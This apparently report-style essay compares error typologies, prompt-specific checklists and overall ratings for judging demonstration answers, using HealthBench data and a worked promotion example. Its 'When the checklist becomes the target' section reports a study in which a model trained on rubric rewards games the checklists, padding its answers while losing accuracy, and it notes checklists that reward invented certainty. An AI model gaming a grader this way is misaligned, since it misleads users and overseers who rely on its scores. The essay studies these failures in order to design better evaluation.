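HealthBench includes physicians' own answers to many of its prompts, and these answers are close to demonstrations. The researchers also compared them with deliberately bad answers, which a model had written to satisfy an unrelated checklist. On the physicians' checklists, the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. Some of the other cases may have been ties, and the comparison ignored how many points each criterion was worth. Even so, a project that accepted or rejected answers based on these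 scores would make many mistakes.

### When the checklist becomes the target

Writers who know that a checklist will decide their pay may write to satisfy it. The clearest evidence of what can go wrong comes from training models on checklist scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and rewarded it for meeting the points on each question's checklist.

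Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's HealthBench score also rose, so the physicians' checklists did not reveal the decline either.

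This is probably because checklists mostly reward answers for including content. In the training checklists, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, those shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is easy to list what an answer should contain but hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. They ran each version of the training only once, and the judges without checklists were also models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

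Human writers don't practise on thousands of prompts with instant scores, so they would probably exploit a checklist less thoroughly than a model would. But unlike the model in this experiment, they can read the checklist, so they could easily earn the points by mentioning every item briefly.

Graders can be too generous as well. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the software grader wrongly gave credit. In 36.0% the answer met only part of a requirement, in 34.6% the grader inferred something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted something merely related to the requirement. Putting only one requirement in each point is a simple remedy for the first problem and should help human reviewers too.

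Checklists can also reward false certainty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests checklists on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one example, an answer that stated a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one. A reviewer marking factual errors would have had good reason to object to the invented figure, though this is a single case from a test designed to find such failures.

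Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some checklist points at random during training, so the model can't rely on a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists before training begins. A demonstration project could keep its checklists from the writers, but writers should know how reviewers will judge their work. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general standards with a few marked examples, and keep the checklist for each prompt private until the writer has finished.

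### Fixed typology or checklist?

The two methods have roughly opposite strengths:

| | Fixed error typology | Prompt-specific checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing it | Once per project | Once per prompt |
| Missing content | Each reviewer decides what is missing | The list names it in advance |
| Unexpected errors | Any reviewer who notices one can mark it | They count only if the list happens to cover them |
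| Unexpected merits | No credit | No credit |
| What reviewers have to agree on | The place, type and severity of each error | Yes or no for each point |
| Main way to get a high score undeservedly | Write little and take no risks | Mention everything on the list |

The HealthBench figures don't confirm that checklists are more reliable, although they should be, since reviewers all answer the same questions. Agreement between reviewers is also of little use when the question is vague. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) warns that yes-or-no questions are often too general, so an answer can pass despite serious flaws or missing information.

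The cost of writing checklists is a bigger obstacle for demonstrations than for tests like HealthBench. A test can reuse its checklists for every new model, whereas a demonstration project would usually use each one only once. At Mercor, writers already list what makes an answer ideal, so the extra cost would be small. But if the same person writes both the checklist and the answer, the answer is almost certain to score well, so someone else should at least review the checklist.

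Sharing criteria among similar prompts takes less work. *RubricRAG* (2026) uses 37 criteria that each apply to many HealthBench conversations, and five very general ones. A project could add a similar list to its guidelines for each type of prompt.

### Two answers to one request

Suppose the prompt is "My boss has offered me the chance to run the team I work in. I love the technical work and don't know if I'd enjoy managing. Should I take it?" One invented answer is generic and has 80 words:

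Whether to take a promotion depends on your goals. Managing people can bring higher pay, more influence and new skills, but it can also mean more stress and less time for technical work. It helps to list the pros and cons, talk to people you trust and think about where you want to be in five years. You could also ask your employer for details about the role.

The other is specific and has 100 words:

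Before you decide, it would help to find out how much technical work the job would leave you and whether you could go back. For the first, you could ask to see your manager's calendar for last month, which is more reliable than a job description. For the second, some companies let people manage for six months and return to their old post if it doesn't suit them, which is easier to agree before you accept. You could then consider whether a week of meetings would bother you more than a team that someone else runs. If it would, you could ask about a senior technical post instead.

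The specific answer has one minor error, "its" for "it's", which comes to 10 points per 1,000 words. With a scaling factor of 0.75, it scores 92.5. The generic answer has no obvious errors and scores 100. Both are above the pass mark of 85, but the weaker answer scores higher.

A reviewer could mark the generic answer as incomplete because it ignores the user's doubts about managing. If that is a major error, the answer has 62.5 points per 1,000 words and a score of 53.1. Its result therefore depends on whether the reviewer counts vagueness as an error.

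A checklist for the prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Generic answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a practical way to find out how much technical work the job would leave | 6 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a senior technical post as an alternative | 5 | No | Yes |
| Considers pay or career prospects | 4 | Yes | No |
| Suggests talking to people who know the user | 3 | Yes | No |
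| Tells the user to accept or refuse without considering their doubts | −6 | No | No |

The specific answer gets 11 of 18 points, or 61%, and the generic one gets 7, or 39%. But if a lenient reviewer decided that asking the employer for details meets the first criterion, the generic answer would win with 13 points, or 72%. The idea of a six-month trial, perhaps the most useful suggestion in either answer, earns no points because whoever wrote the checklist didn't think of it.

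Most people asked for an overall judgement would probably prefer the specific answer, since the user could act on it the same day. Some might prefer the generic one because it doesn't assume that the user's company offers trials. An overall judgement is the only one of the three methods that can credit the trial without someone having listed it beforehand. It is also the hardest to explain to a writer who disagrees.

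### Errors as a floor, helpfulness as a separate rating

A project can combine these methods without adding their scores. Under what Sadler calls a conjunctive rule, a demonstration would have to meet separate minimum standards for errors and helpfulness.

The error standard can be the one suggested for the radiator answer, which allows no critical errors, no major content errors and a limited number of language errors. For prompts where an omission could do real harm, the project adds a short checklist of necessary points, and a reviewer marks any missing point as a major error. The checklist should contain only points without which the answer would fail, since it isn't meant to describe an ideal answer. Reviewers can then check the answer for omissions against the list, much as they would check a translation against its source text.

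A second reviewer, who hasn't seen the error marks, rates helpfulness on a short scale:

| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user would have to ask again |
| 2 | The answer is relevant, but would suit almost anyone with a similar question |
| 3 | The answer deals with this user's situation and lets them act or understand |
| 4 | The answer also offers something valuable that most competent answers would lack |

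The generic answer about the promotion would get a 2 and the specific one a 3 or 4. The two results together determine what happens next:

| | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the error standard | Ask for a new answer | Accept, after correcting any minor errors |
| Fails the error standard | Reject | Return for correction |

This design treats errors and dullness differently because errors are usually much easier to fix. Adding an apostrophe takes a second, but improving the generic answer would require new ideas. The design should also reduce the incentive to write cautiously, as long as writers lose no pay for an error they promptly correct, unless they keep making the same one.

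The helpfulness rating is the less dependable half of the design because experts disagree with one another and may favour longer answers. In Xu and colleagues' study, choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time. A project should therefore get a second rating before it rejects an error-free answer, and a third if one of the first two is 2 or lower and the other is 3 or higher. It shouldn't force agreement between a 3 and a 4.

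Independent ratings also require another reading of every answer. A project with a small budget could have one reviewer both mark errors and rate helpfulness, though a reviewer who has just marked six spelling mistakes may find it hard to rate the advice fairly. Answers to easy prompts, such as requests for a definition, may not need a helpfulness rating.

No one appears to have tested this combination on demonstrations. Sadler suggests a demanding test for any list of criteria, which would also work here. Experts who did not help design the rules would look for excellent answers that the rules reject and poor answers that the rules accept. A few examples of either kind would show the project which rule to change.
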